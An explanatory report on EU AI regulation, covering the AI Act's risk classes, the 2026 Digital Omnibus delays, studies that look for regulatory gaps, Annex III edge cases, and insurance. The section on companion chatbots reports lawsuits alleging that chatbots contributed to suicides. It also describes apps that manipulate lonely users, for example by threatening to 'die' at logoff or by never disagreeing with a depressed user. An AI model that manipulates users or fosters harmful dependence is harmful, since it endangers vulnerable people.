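# AI Harms That Fall Between Regulatory Risk Categories

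## How AI law divides responsibility for harm

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly regulate classes of system and address harm only indirectly. The AI Act of the European Union (EU), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by the product they belong to and the use their maker intends, sorts AI models by what they can do, and attaches different duties to each class. Laws on product safety, personal data, online platforms and compensation partly overlap with the Act but use their own classes. A harm can fall between these categories, so that no company had to look for the problem or no authority has the power to stop it. How often that happens depends on the details of the laws, some of which changed in July 2026, when the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the AI Act.

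Researchers have measured a harm from pulse oximeters, devices that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a fingertip. During the covid-19 pandemic the National Health Service (NHS) in England gave patients oximeters to use at home and told them to seek help at a reading of 94% or below. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five of the models against arterial blood samples from 903 intensive-care patients. Readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin, and even an error this small can hide low oxygen in patients near the 94% threshold. When the blood sample showed low oxygen (92% or less), the oximeters still read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for patients with darker skin, depending on the model, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% for patients with lighter skin.

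Those oximeters contain no AI, but the same worry applies to AI that reads pictures of skin, for which there is less evidence. DERM, a program from the company Skin Analytics, sorts images of skin lesions into possible cancers and cases that need no urgent review. According to Skin Analytics' *Regulatory Certification* news page, DERM received a European Class III mark as an autonomous system in February 2025. Class III is for the riskiest medical devices. Most of the evidence on DERM comes from people with white skin. In its *Recommendations*, NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, therefore allows DERM to be used for three years while more evidence is gathered, with a health professional reviewing the cases of people with black or brown skin.

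Nobody has shown that DERM does worse on darker skin. The NICE committee heard that it had missed no cancers in people with the two darkest skin types, but the data were limited. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Dowie, 2025) reviewed eight papers on other programs, most of which found lower accuracy on darker skin. The starkest result came from a Ugandan test in which an app got 17% of diagnoses right on the darkest skin type, compared with a reported 69.9% on light skin. The comparison is rough because the 69.9% came from the app's training results.

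If a skin-cancer program with a European certificate misses more melanomas in Black patients, who had to check for that before the sale, and under which law?

### The classes of the AI Act

The legal scholar Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart". A company whose system meets a common set of rules may sell it across the EU. Article 3 defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but the legislature did most of the estimating in advance by writing lists, so companies do not start from scratch.

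The shortest list is in Article 5, which bans certain practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, from the EU's executive, counts nine:

- manipulation and deception that cause harm
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- reading emotions at work or in education
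- inferring certain protected characteristics from biometric data
- live biometric identification by police in public places
- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Most of the EU AI Act's bans have conditions. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only systems that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Someone therefore has to estimate the harm to know whether the ban applies. The ban on emotion recognition at work has an exception for medical or safety reasons.

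Next come high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet strict requirements. An AI system gets into this class in one of two ways. It can be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, under one of the safety laws in Annex I of the Act, where that law calls for an outside check; many medical devices are in this position. Or its intended use can be on the list in Annex III, which includes recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring and border control. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must then do the following:

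- run a risk-management system for the product's whole life
- control the quality of the training data and examine it for bias
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs
- give customers proper instructions and make human oversight possible
- reach adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The second duty matters most for the skin program because it is where the AI Act specifies who must check whether patients are missing from the data.

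The Act's high-risk requirements apply in full to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Section B covers cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery. An AI safety component in a Section B product still counts as high-risk, but almost nothing in the Act applies to it directly, so the sector's own rules have to incorporate the requirements.

A third group of duties concerns disclosure. Under Article 50, a chatbot's provider must ensure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of generative AI must mark its output as artificial. The Commission places these duties in a separate "limited risk" level of its four-level pyramid. Gasiola and colleagues count only three levels, because legal scholars have argued that "limited risk" is not a distinct level. That argument has merit, since a chatbot that screens job applicants can be high-risk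 and also subject to disclosure duties.

All other systems fall into the remainder, which has no definition of its own. The Commission says that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. For the remainder, the Act merely encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Article 4 also places a weak duty on every provider and every deployer, the organisation that uses a system in its work, to support AI literacy among staff. Before the European Union weakened this duty in July 2026, companies had to ensure literacy. A system whose use is listed in Annex III can also end up in the remainder. If the provider judges that it poses no significant risk, Article 6(3) lets the provider take it out of the high-risk class after documenting the reasons and registering the system. Gasiola and colleagues use the phrase "risk hacking" for the danger that providers will pick whichever way of measuring risk gets them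 the lower class.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. A hospital supplier, for example, might build a language model into a note-taking tool. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate and adversarially test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties apply to the model, so if the supplier's tool garbles a patient's notes, the rules on systems determine who should have tested the tool.

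### The other layers

The Act leaves older law in place. Its ninth recital, one of the numbered explanations that come before the articles, keeps existing rights and remedies intact, compensation included. Four bodies of law matter most:

- Product safety law obliges makers to show, before sale, that a device, toy or machine is safe.
- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs any use of personal data and restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone.
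- Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must assess the risks their services pose to society, reduce them and submit to audits.
- Liability law lets an injured person claim compensation afterwards.

Each law sorts AI systems by a different criterion, such as the product, the presence of personal data, the number of users, or the type of damage. A system can therefore be in the strictest class of one law and outside another altogether.

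### Who carries the duties and who checks

The AI Act gives the provider most of the duties. A deployer of a high-risk system, such as a hospital or an employer, must follow the instructions and keep a person in charge of the system. Public authorities, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price insurance, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, before using a high-risk system. A company that changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties.

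Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. For nearly all the uses in Annex III, the provider does this check itself; only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Products follow the procedure in their own safety law, with the AI requirements added. For a Class III medical device, that procedure involves a notified body, an independent organisation that the state has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees. If a product law lets manufacturers certify themselves by following official technical standards, they may still do so, provided they also follow standards that cover all the AI requirements.

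After the sale, national market surveillance authorities take over. They can investigate a system and order it off the market. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Under the amended Act, it alone also supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine. Within the first group, national authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, as well as certain systems from police, border agencies and financial institutions. A national authority that suspects a breach in an area the AI Office supervises can ask it to step in. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will, and if not, why.

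Equality bodies and data protection authorities have a smaller role. Article 77 lets them obtain documents that companies keep under the Act, through the market surveillance authority. It doesn't let them order changes to a system, though they keep any powers they have under other laws. Article 77 is also useful only if the documents exist, and providers of systems outside the Act's regulated categories have little reason to write them.

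People harmed by an AI system can complain to an authority. The heaviest fines, for the banned practices, reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but none of that money goes to the person harmed.

### What applies now

The Act takes effect in stages. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a reprint of the amended Article 113, lists most of the dates.

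| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies and authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including transparency duties and fines for model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of output from generative systems already on sale before August 2026 |
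| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products in Annex I |

The last two dates replace those in the original text, which were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The European Union said it delayed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted the date to depend on a finding that the standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates.

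As of December 2026, none of the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, and even the article that defines the high-risk class has been postponed. If an employer uses AI to sort CVs, neither the employer nor the software's maker has to meet the Act's requirements on data, logs or oversight. Both are still bound by discrimination law and the GDPR.

The delay will also have lasting effects because, under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules don't apply to systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that lawfully sells even one copy of a type and model before the deadline can go on selling copies of that type and model for years without new obligations. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age. AI software tends to change often, so the exemption may end quickly for some products,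 depending on what counts as a "significant" change.

This leaves the skin-cancer program under device law alone until August 2028. MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), non-binding guidance from the EU's group of national device regulators, acknowledges that device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. It does require clinical data that represent the device's intended use, which, according to the guidance, includes patients' race and ethnicity. So a manufacturer that sells a program for all adults should already have tested it on dark skin, and the notified body should have asked for the results. The AI Act will add an explicit duty to search the training data for bias and correct it. A version that reaches the EU market before August 2028 and never changes much may escape that duty.

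### What counts as a gap

The skin program shows why "gap" needs a stricter definition than "a harm the AI Act does not cover". A gap is a harm for which at least one of four things is missing: a law that applies to the system, a duty to look for that harm, an authority able to act on it, or a remedy for the victim. Any one of these can be missing even when the other three are present.

- No law for the system: a city council ranks districts for new playgrounds with software that uses no personal data and is not a regulated product. The AI Act adds nothing beyond staff literacy, and only general administrative law limits the decision.
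- No duty to look: a public body scores applications for permits with AI. In the Omnibus the European Union named such tools as a source of bias and let their providers process sensitive data to find it, then added that nobody is obliged to. The GDPR's impact assessment may fill part of the hole.
- No authority: a small firm's chatbot, built on another company's model, passes itself off as human in a country that has not yet appointed an AI authority.
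- No remedy: a chatbot tells people that a shop has closed, and the shop loses customers. EU product liability law covers injured people and their property, and a business's lost sales fall outside it, so the owner depends on national law.

By this measure, the skin program is a weaker example than it first appears, because a law applies, the maker has to test the program, a regulator can act, and a patient with a late diagnosis can sue. It is unclear whether the testing requirement means anyone must check for unequal performance as a wrong in itself when the average is good enough to pass.

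### Deliberate exclusions

Some systems are outside the Act because the legislature decided to leave them out, and it is better to keep these apart from gaps.

The largest exclusion is military, defence and national security use. Article 2(3), which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in the context of the amended Act, excludes systems used exclusively for those purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. National security remains a matter for the member states. Because the exclusion requires exclusive use, the Act applies when a border agency or police force uses a military surveillance tool for ordinary law enforcement.

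The second exemption is for scientific research. AI that a laboratory develops and uses solely for research is exempt, and so is most testing before a product reaches the market. Trials in real-world conditions are not exempt, because they may involve members of the public.

The third exclusion is for private use. The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a person who uses a chatbot at home to plan a diet doesn't have to do a risk assessment. The company behind the chatbot still has all its duties.

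The postponed dates and the exemption for older systems were also deliberate, but they leave those systems within the Act's scope. Only the duties don't apply, either for a few years or, for older systems, until the design changes. The four-part test therefore still applies to the harm these systems cause in the meantime.

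## How researchers look for gaps, and what they have found

Some researchers look for gaps by reading the law to see what it leaves out. Others interview people who build and use AI, sort real systems into the AI Act's classes, or compare policies with a list of known risks. Because these methods start from different material, they miss different gaps.

### Reading the exclusions

Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, searched the Act for kinds of system that it exempts and found seven. For each, they asked why the legislature left it out, which other rules apply, and whether those rules protect fundamental rights well enough.

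- **National security:** National law applies instead. The Dutch intelligence services must use accurate data and trustworthy models, which arguably matches the Act, but nothing makes other countries do the same.
- **Military:** International humanitarian law applies, but courts enforce it years late, if at all.
- **Foreign authorities that help EU police and courts:** The foreign partner must offer adequate safeguards for people's rights. The agency that works with the partner seems to be the one that decides whether it does.
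- **Transport:** Sector laws on cars, aircraft, ships and trains take over the Act's requirements. The authors found these rules too unclear to assess.
- **Personal use:** The GDPR, platform law, criminal law and tort law (the law on compensating wrongs) each catch some cases, but in the authors' view they don't deal with the dangers effectively.
- **Research:** Academic codes of conduct apply. The Act doesn't define research, so an organisation could call the use of a harmful system an experiment.
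- **Free and open-source software:** General law applies, but the authors think it is hard to enforce against AI.

Some of these verdicts are weaker than others. The paper itself concludes that transport isn't really exempt, because the requirements only move to other laws. It also makes two claims about open-source software that the Act contradicts. The first is that an open general-purpose model is exempt from the rules for such models even if it poses a systemic risk. But the exemption in Article 2(12) covers systems, and Article 53(2), which spares open models some paperwork, doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The second is that people lose their right to an explanation when the system that judged them is open-source. That right exists only for high-risk systems in Annex III, and the open-source exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems.

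Their complaint about personal use is stronger. Someone who uses AI privately to answer messages doesn't have to tell the recipients, which they call a serious gap. The company behind the tool still has to mark the tool's output as artificial, but a mark that only software can read won't help the recipient.

This method can find only exclusions that the legislature wrote down, so the seven categories omit ordinary systems that the Act leaves unregulated by default. The method also doesn't measure how often people are harmed.

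### Asking the people who build the systems

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on 38 interviews that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held with providers, deployers and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eighteen members of the public also took part in focus groups and interviews.

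The eleven main use cases came from asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. One tool analyses asylum seekers' language to work out where they come from. Another assesses young children's reading. A third, used mostly to catch insurance fraud, estimates whether someone who reports a theft to the police is lying.

FRA had judged beforehand that these systems could be high-risk. The interviewees often disagreed or weren't sure, and two people sometimes classified the same system differently. Some gave reasons that have no basis in the Act. One said the system wasn't high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another said safeguards had already ruled out every risk. Others relied on Article 6(3), the exception for listed uses that pose no significant risk.

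Some providers went further and doubted that their product was AI at all. A provider of employment software thought it fell outside the Act because it used no deep learning, but said that even this simple system threatened people's rights. Another provider in the same field expected companies to switch to regression tools, which are simple statistical models, and then say they don't do AI. The Commission published guidelines on the definition of AI in 2025, after the interviews, but FRA considers them open to interpretation too.

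None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mostly at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risk, and some tested for bias. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. A legal duty to look for a harm won't achieve much if the people responsible have never thought of that harm.

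Thirty-eight interviews can't show how common any of this is. FRA also kept the systems anonymous, so when two interviewees disagreed, outsiders can't check who was right. Some of the confusion may have cleared up since, because the interviews took place before the Commission had offered any guidance on the high-risk class. That guidance was due in February 2026 but was still a draft in July, when the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) commented on it in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

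### Sorting real systems into classes

Researchers can find confusion through interviews, but they have to count systems to learn how many fall into each class. An early attempt came from appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. Its study, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), classified 106 systems under the drafts of the Act that existed at the time. The systems came from a public library and covered business functions from marketing to legal work.

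appliedAI put 19 of 106 systems (18%) in the high-risk class and 44 (42%) in the low-risk class. One might have been prohibited. The other 42 (40%) were unclear, so the true high-risk share could have been from 18% to 58%. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk. Many of the unclear cases depended on the meaning of a few words. For example, the law requires some companies to look for money laundering, and appliedAI couldn't tell whether software that does this counts as law enforcement on behalf of a public authority.

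Those figures are out of date because the legislature later rewrote the classification rules and added the exception in Article 6(3). appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) repeats the exercise on 628 German startups under the final Act. A language model with web search collected 2,451 uses of AI from the startups' public descriptions. Five language models then classified each use by majority vote, and two human reviewers checked the results. Each startup received the class of its riskiest use.

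The reviewers couldn't classify 69 startups. Of the remaining 559, they put 142 (25%) in the high-risk class, 147 (26%) in a class with only transparency duties, and 270 (48%) in the low-risk class. They found no prohibited systems. The institute concludes that the high-risk share is well above the 5–15% the Commission predicted in 2021.

That comparison is imperfect because the Commission predicted a share of AI applications, while the institute counted startups by their riskiest product, and the startups had about four uses each. The high-risk share of all uses could be anywhere from 6% or 7%, if each high-risk startup had just one high-risk use, to about 25%, if all their uses were high-risk. The low end is within the Commission's range.

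The count also depended heavily on the two reviewers. The language models alone put 197 startups in the high-risk class, and the reviewers moved 55 of them to a lower-risk class. When the reviewers disagreed, they discussed the case and picked the "most reasonable" class. The share of unclear cases fell from 40% in 2023 to 11% in 2026, probably partly because reviewers settled doubtful cases and partly because the law became clearer.

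The study is skewed because the reviewers ignored the exception in Article 6(3), which would shrink the high-risk class. It is also out of date, because they finished before the Digital Omnibus on AI and expected it to change only dates, but it also largely removed machinery from the Act's direct scope.

Even a perfect count would show only how the startups are classified, not whether they harm people. The institute gives the example of shift-planning software, which may be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers and high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. Nobody checked whether any of the 270 low-risk startups harms people, though a harm that the classification misses would be found among them.

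### Comparing policies with a catalogue of risks

The last method starts from harms. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have compiled a catalogue of AI risks from lists published by others. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the catalogue began in August 2024 with about 770 entries from 43 lists, and now sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

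Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, compared this catalogue with more than 950 documents, such as laws, bills and standards, from the AGORA archive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, keeps the archive. According to CSET's page on the project, the team tested five language models against six human reviewers on six documents, then used the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score the whole archive.

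In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) scored 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 on a scale of 1 to 3 for each risk. A 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, a 2 means it mentions the risk briefly with no specific measures, and a 3 means it sets out measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more. Some of their results, including the five least-mentioned risks, are below.

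| Risk | Documents that mention it | Of those, documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 | 73 (22%) |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 32 (38%) |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 (5%) |
| Increased inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 (19%) |
| Concentration of power and unfairly shared benefits | 21 | 1 (5%) |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
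| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 9 | 1 (11%) |
| Welfare and rights of AI systems | 0 | – |

For no risk did even half of the documents that mentioned it set out detailed measures.

Hung and colleagues also looked for sectors that get too little attention. In a separate MIT study, 272 experts had rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk, from 1 to 5. Hung and colleagues converted each rating *v* to a scale from 0 to 1, using (*v* − 1)/4, then subtracted the proportion of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, which converts to 1, and only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the mismatch is 0.8. To get one score per sector, they squared its 24 mismatches, averaged them and took the square root. Finance had the largest mismatch. In a second version of the score, which also counted how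 detailed the documents were, finance and health care had the worst scores.

This doesn't mean American banks and hospitals can use AI however they like, because AGORA mostly leaves out laws that apply to everyone, and both sectors have plenty of general regulation. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and present the scores as a guide to where to look next. Most mismatches are also positive whatever the law does, because few documents name every sector.

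Coverage is just as easy to overestimate, because a document can mention a risk without controlling it. The 684 documents include proposals as well as enacted laws, so a bill that never passed can count as coverage. Even a score of 3 shows only that a text describes measures, not whether anyone has to follow them or does.

The language model that scores the documents also makes mistakes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, warns that the model tends to overstate how much documents cover. In its *AI Governance Map*, it adds that the model misinterpreted "governance failure" so badly that the risk's place among the most covered is unreliable. Hung and colleagues used a stricter rule that required a document to explain how governance might fail, not just describe a committee. The rule still produced 267 mentions, more than for almost any other risk, and nobody has shown that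 it fixed the problem. The initiative was still running a systematic check of the scores in 2026.

A catalogue also reflects the interests of whoever wrote it. Kobie reported in *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* that none of the lists behind the first edition covered all 23 of its subdomains, and that the best covered 70%. Merging the lists helps, but a risk missing from all of them can't show up as neglected. AI welfare shows up as the least covered risk only because researchers thought to list it. A catalogue built from complaints to consumer bodies would probably show quite different gaps.

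### A worked example

The table combines this last method with the four-part test from the previous section. It covers five harms and five bodies of EU law as they apply in December 2026. Each cell lists the parts of the test (*law*, *duty* to look for the harm, *authority*, *remedy*) that the body of law supplies for that harm.

| Harm | AI Act | Product safety law | GDPR | Digital Services Act | Liability and discrimination law | Missing |
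|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skin-cancer program misses melanomas on dark skin | law | law, duty, authority | law | – | remedy | Perhaps a duty to compare groups |
| Software that sorts CVs marks women down | law | – | law, authority, perhaps duty | – | law, remedy | Perhaps a duty |
| A smart speaker records a guest in its owner's home | law | law | law, duty, authority, remedy (maker only) | – | – | All four, for the owner |
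| A chatbot says that a shop has closed, and the shop loses customers | law | – | – | – | remedy in some countries | Duty, authority, perhaps remedy |
| A very large platform recommends false election stories | law | – | law | law, duty, authority | – | In practice, a remedy |

The AI Act applies to all five systems, if only through its weak duty to support staff AI literacy. In December 2026, however, it doesn't require anyone to look for any of these five harms in them, and most of the protection comes from older law. A study that counted mentions might still report that the Act covers every row.

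Lawyers who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether the CV row shows a gap, because one cell depends on a contested reading of the GDPR. The GDPR makes companies assess the risks of some kinds of data processing before they start. A lawyer who thinks this assessment must cover discrimination would fill in "duty" and find no gap. A lawyer who thinks it covers only misuse of data would find one, at least until the Act's own duty to examine data for bias takes effect in December 2027.

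Constantino and van der Linden count the smart speaker as a gap because guests may not know that it is listening. The table only partly supports this. The owner probably has no duties under the AI Act or the GDPR, since both exempt purely personal use. But the maker has duties if the speaker processes the guest's personal data, and the guest can complain to a data protection authority.

The shop has the weakest protection, although its loss is easy to describe and price. By contrast, the platform must look for the risk of false election stories and the Commission can fine the platform, but a misled voter would struggle to prove a loss that a court could compensate.

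## Uses the high-risk list leaves out

For software outside regulated products, the AI Act's duties to look for harm depend mainly on Annex III, the closed list of high-risk uses. A provider has to answer five questions to find out whether its system is in the high-risk class:

1. Is it an AI system at all?
2. What does the provider intend people to use it for?
3. Is that use in Annex III?
4. Does the system meet one of the conditions for an exemption under Article 6(3)?
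5. Does it profile people? If so, the exemption is unavailable.

The duties for uses on the high-risk list start only on 2 December 2027, but the Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 that show how it would interpret the list. The part on Annex III, which contains the list, runs to nearly 150 pages, mostly examples. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but market surveillance authorities will probably start from them.

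### What the system is, and what it is for

Under Article 3, an AI system works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Commission's separate guidelines on this definition exclude systems that merely speed up or approximate long-established methods such as linear or logistic regression, according to the *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU authority that coordinates national insurance supervisors. An employer who scores applicants with a regression formula may therefore be outside the Act while a competitor who uses a neural network is inside it, even if both reject the same people. One of the software providers in FRA's interviews expected companies to avoid the Act this way.

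The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Misuse falls outside this purpose, even when the provider could easily foresee it. The Commission explains in the draft that a system with a listed purpose stays on the list even if a person approves every result, because the Act already expects human oversight of high-risk systems.

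### Whether the use is on the list

Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. A system used in one of these areas can still fall outside the list, because the Act names only particular uses within each area. The Commission's examples show that the distinction between listed and unlisted uses can be fine.

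| High-risk | Not on the list | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing a person's health insurance | Deciding whether the health insurer pays that person's claim | The list names risk assessment and pricing, not claims |
| Scoring a person who wants a mortgage | Scoring a company owner who backs the company's loan | The company is the main beneficiary of the credit |
| A smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from heart rate | Software that infers mood from the wording of a text | Heart rate counts as biometric data and wording doesn't |
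| Drafting a judge's decision in a small claim | Transcribing the court hearing | Transcription involves no legal reasoning |

The systems in the middle column fall outside the high-risk list because the wording of Annex III doesn't cover them. The Commission still accepts that claims software can affect whether people get the benefit of their health insurance, and that errors in a court transcript can affect fundamental rights.

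Some exclusions depend on who uses the system. An AI safety system in a waterworks is on the list only if the state has identified the operator as a critical entity. The same system with the same fault would be off the list at a smaller works whose operator the state hasn't identified. In 2023, appliedAI couldn't classify software that looks for money laundering, but the Commission now addresses one such case. An accounting firm that runs the software to meet its own legal obligations isn't acting on behalf of the police, so the software isn't high-risk as a law enforcement tool.

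### The exemption, and who checks it

A provider whose system is on the list can still take it out of the high-risk class if the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed document.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a finished assessment without proper human review. One example is software that spots odd grades in a teacher's marking.
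- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the laws relevant to a benefits claim without analysing the claim.

Lawyers call this exemption the filter. The Commission wants it read narrowly, and a system that ranks applicants or labels documents "useful" or "less useful" doesn't qualify. But in the Commission's view, a provider that meets one of the four conditions doesn't have to show separately that its system is safe, and the Commission accepts that some risk may remain.

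A system that returns incomplete forms to applicants can count as performing a narrow procedural task. If it wrongly marks forms as incomplete more often when the applicant's documents are in Arabic, those applicants could lose weeks, and the high-risk rules would not require the provider to test for the problem.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. The Act borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. This rule applies no matter whom the system evaluates. In one of the Commission's examples, software compares hiring decisions with past ones to find inconsistencies, which could otherwise qualify for the exemption, but it stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters who did the interviews. Since most software that judges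 people profiles them, the exemption mainly applies to software that handles documents.

The provider makes this assessment itself. Before the sale, it must write down the system's purpose, the listed use it falls under, the condition it meets, and why it doesn't profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this registration in the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the EU kept it in the final law as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, and shortened the entry that providers must file. The provider keeps the full assessment, and national authorities can ask for it.

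Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority with good reason to think that an exempted system is really high-risk can evaluate it, order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and demand corrective action. The authority can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those requirements.

These checks depend on the provider admitting that its system is on the list. A provider that uses the filter leaves a file and a database entry for the authority to find, but one that decides at the third question that its system isn't on the list has nothing to document or register. The Act therefore produces better records of cautious providers than of those that never saw a problem. An authority can still disagree with a provider's decision, but it would probably need a complaint, a news story or a lucky inspection to learn that the system exists.

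### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play the part of a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Several families blame chatbots for a relative's death. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a character on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, a general assistant that many people also use for company. OpenAI has denied responsibility. The Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported in 2023 that a man had killed himself after six weeks of talking to a chatbot about climate change.

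Complaints and press reports contain allegations, and a settlement doesn't establish what caused a death. But they make the harm foreseeable, and three parts of the AI Act might address it.

Article 5 bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. This might cover an app that threatens to "die" when a lonely user tries to log off. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that harms a depressed user by keeping them company through the night and never disagreeing. A second ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or social or economic situation, so it fits a 14-year-old better than a lonely adult. Both bans apply only if distorting people's behaviour is the system's objective or effect, and neither requires providers to monitor their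 users' wellbeing.

The disclosure duty for chatbots in Article 50 has applied since August 2026, but it would have done little in the Florida case. Character.AI already displayed a notice that its characters' words were made up, and people can depend on a companion they know is artificial.

That leaves Annex III, and none of its eight areas covers companionship. Some similar products are on the list. The Commission would treat a chatbot that sorts contacts with emergency mental health services by urgency as high-risk, because it decides who gets help first. A companion that judged its user's mood from tone of voice would count as emotion recognition, like the smartwatch in the table. But a companion that infers despair from typed messages uses no biometric data, so it isn't on the list. The maker of the watch will have to run a risk-management system for the product's whole life, while the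 maker of the text companion won't, although the companion seems much more dangerous.

Authorities can still use data protection law. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million. The fine was for using people's data without a valid legal basis and for having no working age check, not for harming anyone's mental health.

Under the four-part test, a law applies to companion chatbots, authorities can act against some of them, and families can sue, but no one has a duty to look for the harm. A company that sells its chatbot as a treatment for depression may bring it under medical device law, which requires clinical evidence, so companies have a reason to promise friendship instead.

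### Motor and home insurance

Drivers in the EU must have motor insurance, and mortgage lenders commonly insist on home insurance. The only insurance Annex III covers is life and health insurance, and the Commission confirms in the draft that car and home policies fall outside it. The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025) warned EIOPA that AI in motor or home insurance might affect access to essential services, and that claims-settlement software could have life-altering financial consequences.

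EIOPA's August 2025 opinion to national supervisors covers AI systems in insurance that the Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk. It explains what insurance law already requires for these systems, mainly under the Solvency II Directive, which governs how insurers run their business, and the Insurance Distribution Directive, which governs how they treat customers.

In EIOPA's reading, an insurer should first assess the impact of each system by considering how many customers it affects, how vulnerable they are, how sensitive the data are and how far the system acts alone. It should also consider whether the type of insurance is compulsory or important for financial inclusion, which should put motor pricing among the more serious cases. The insurer should then choose safeguards in proportion to the impact: records, human oversight, results that staff can explain, and regular monitoring,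 including measures of fairness where appropriate.

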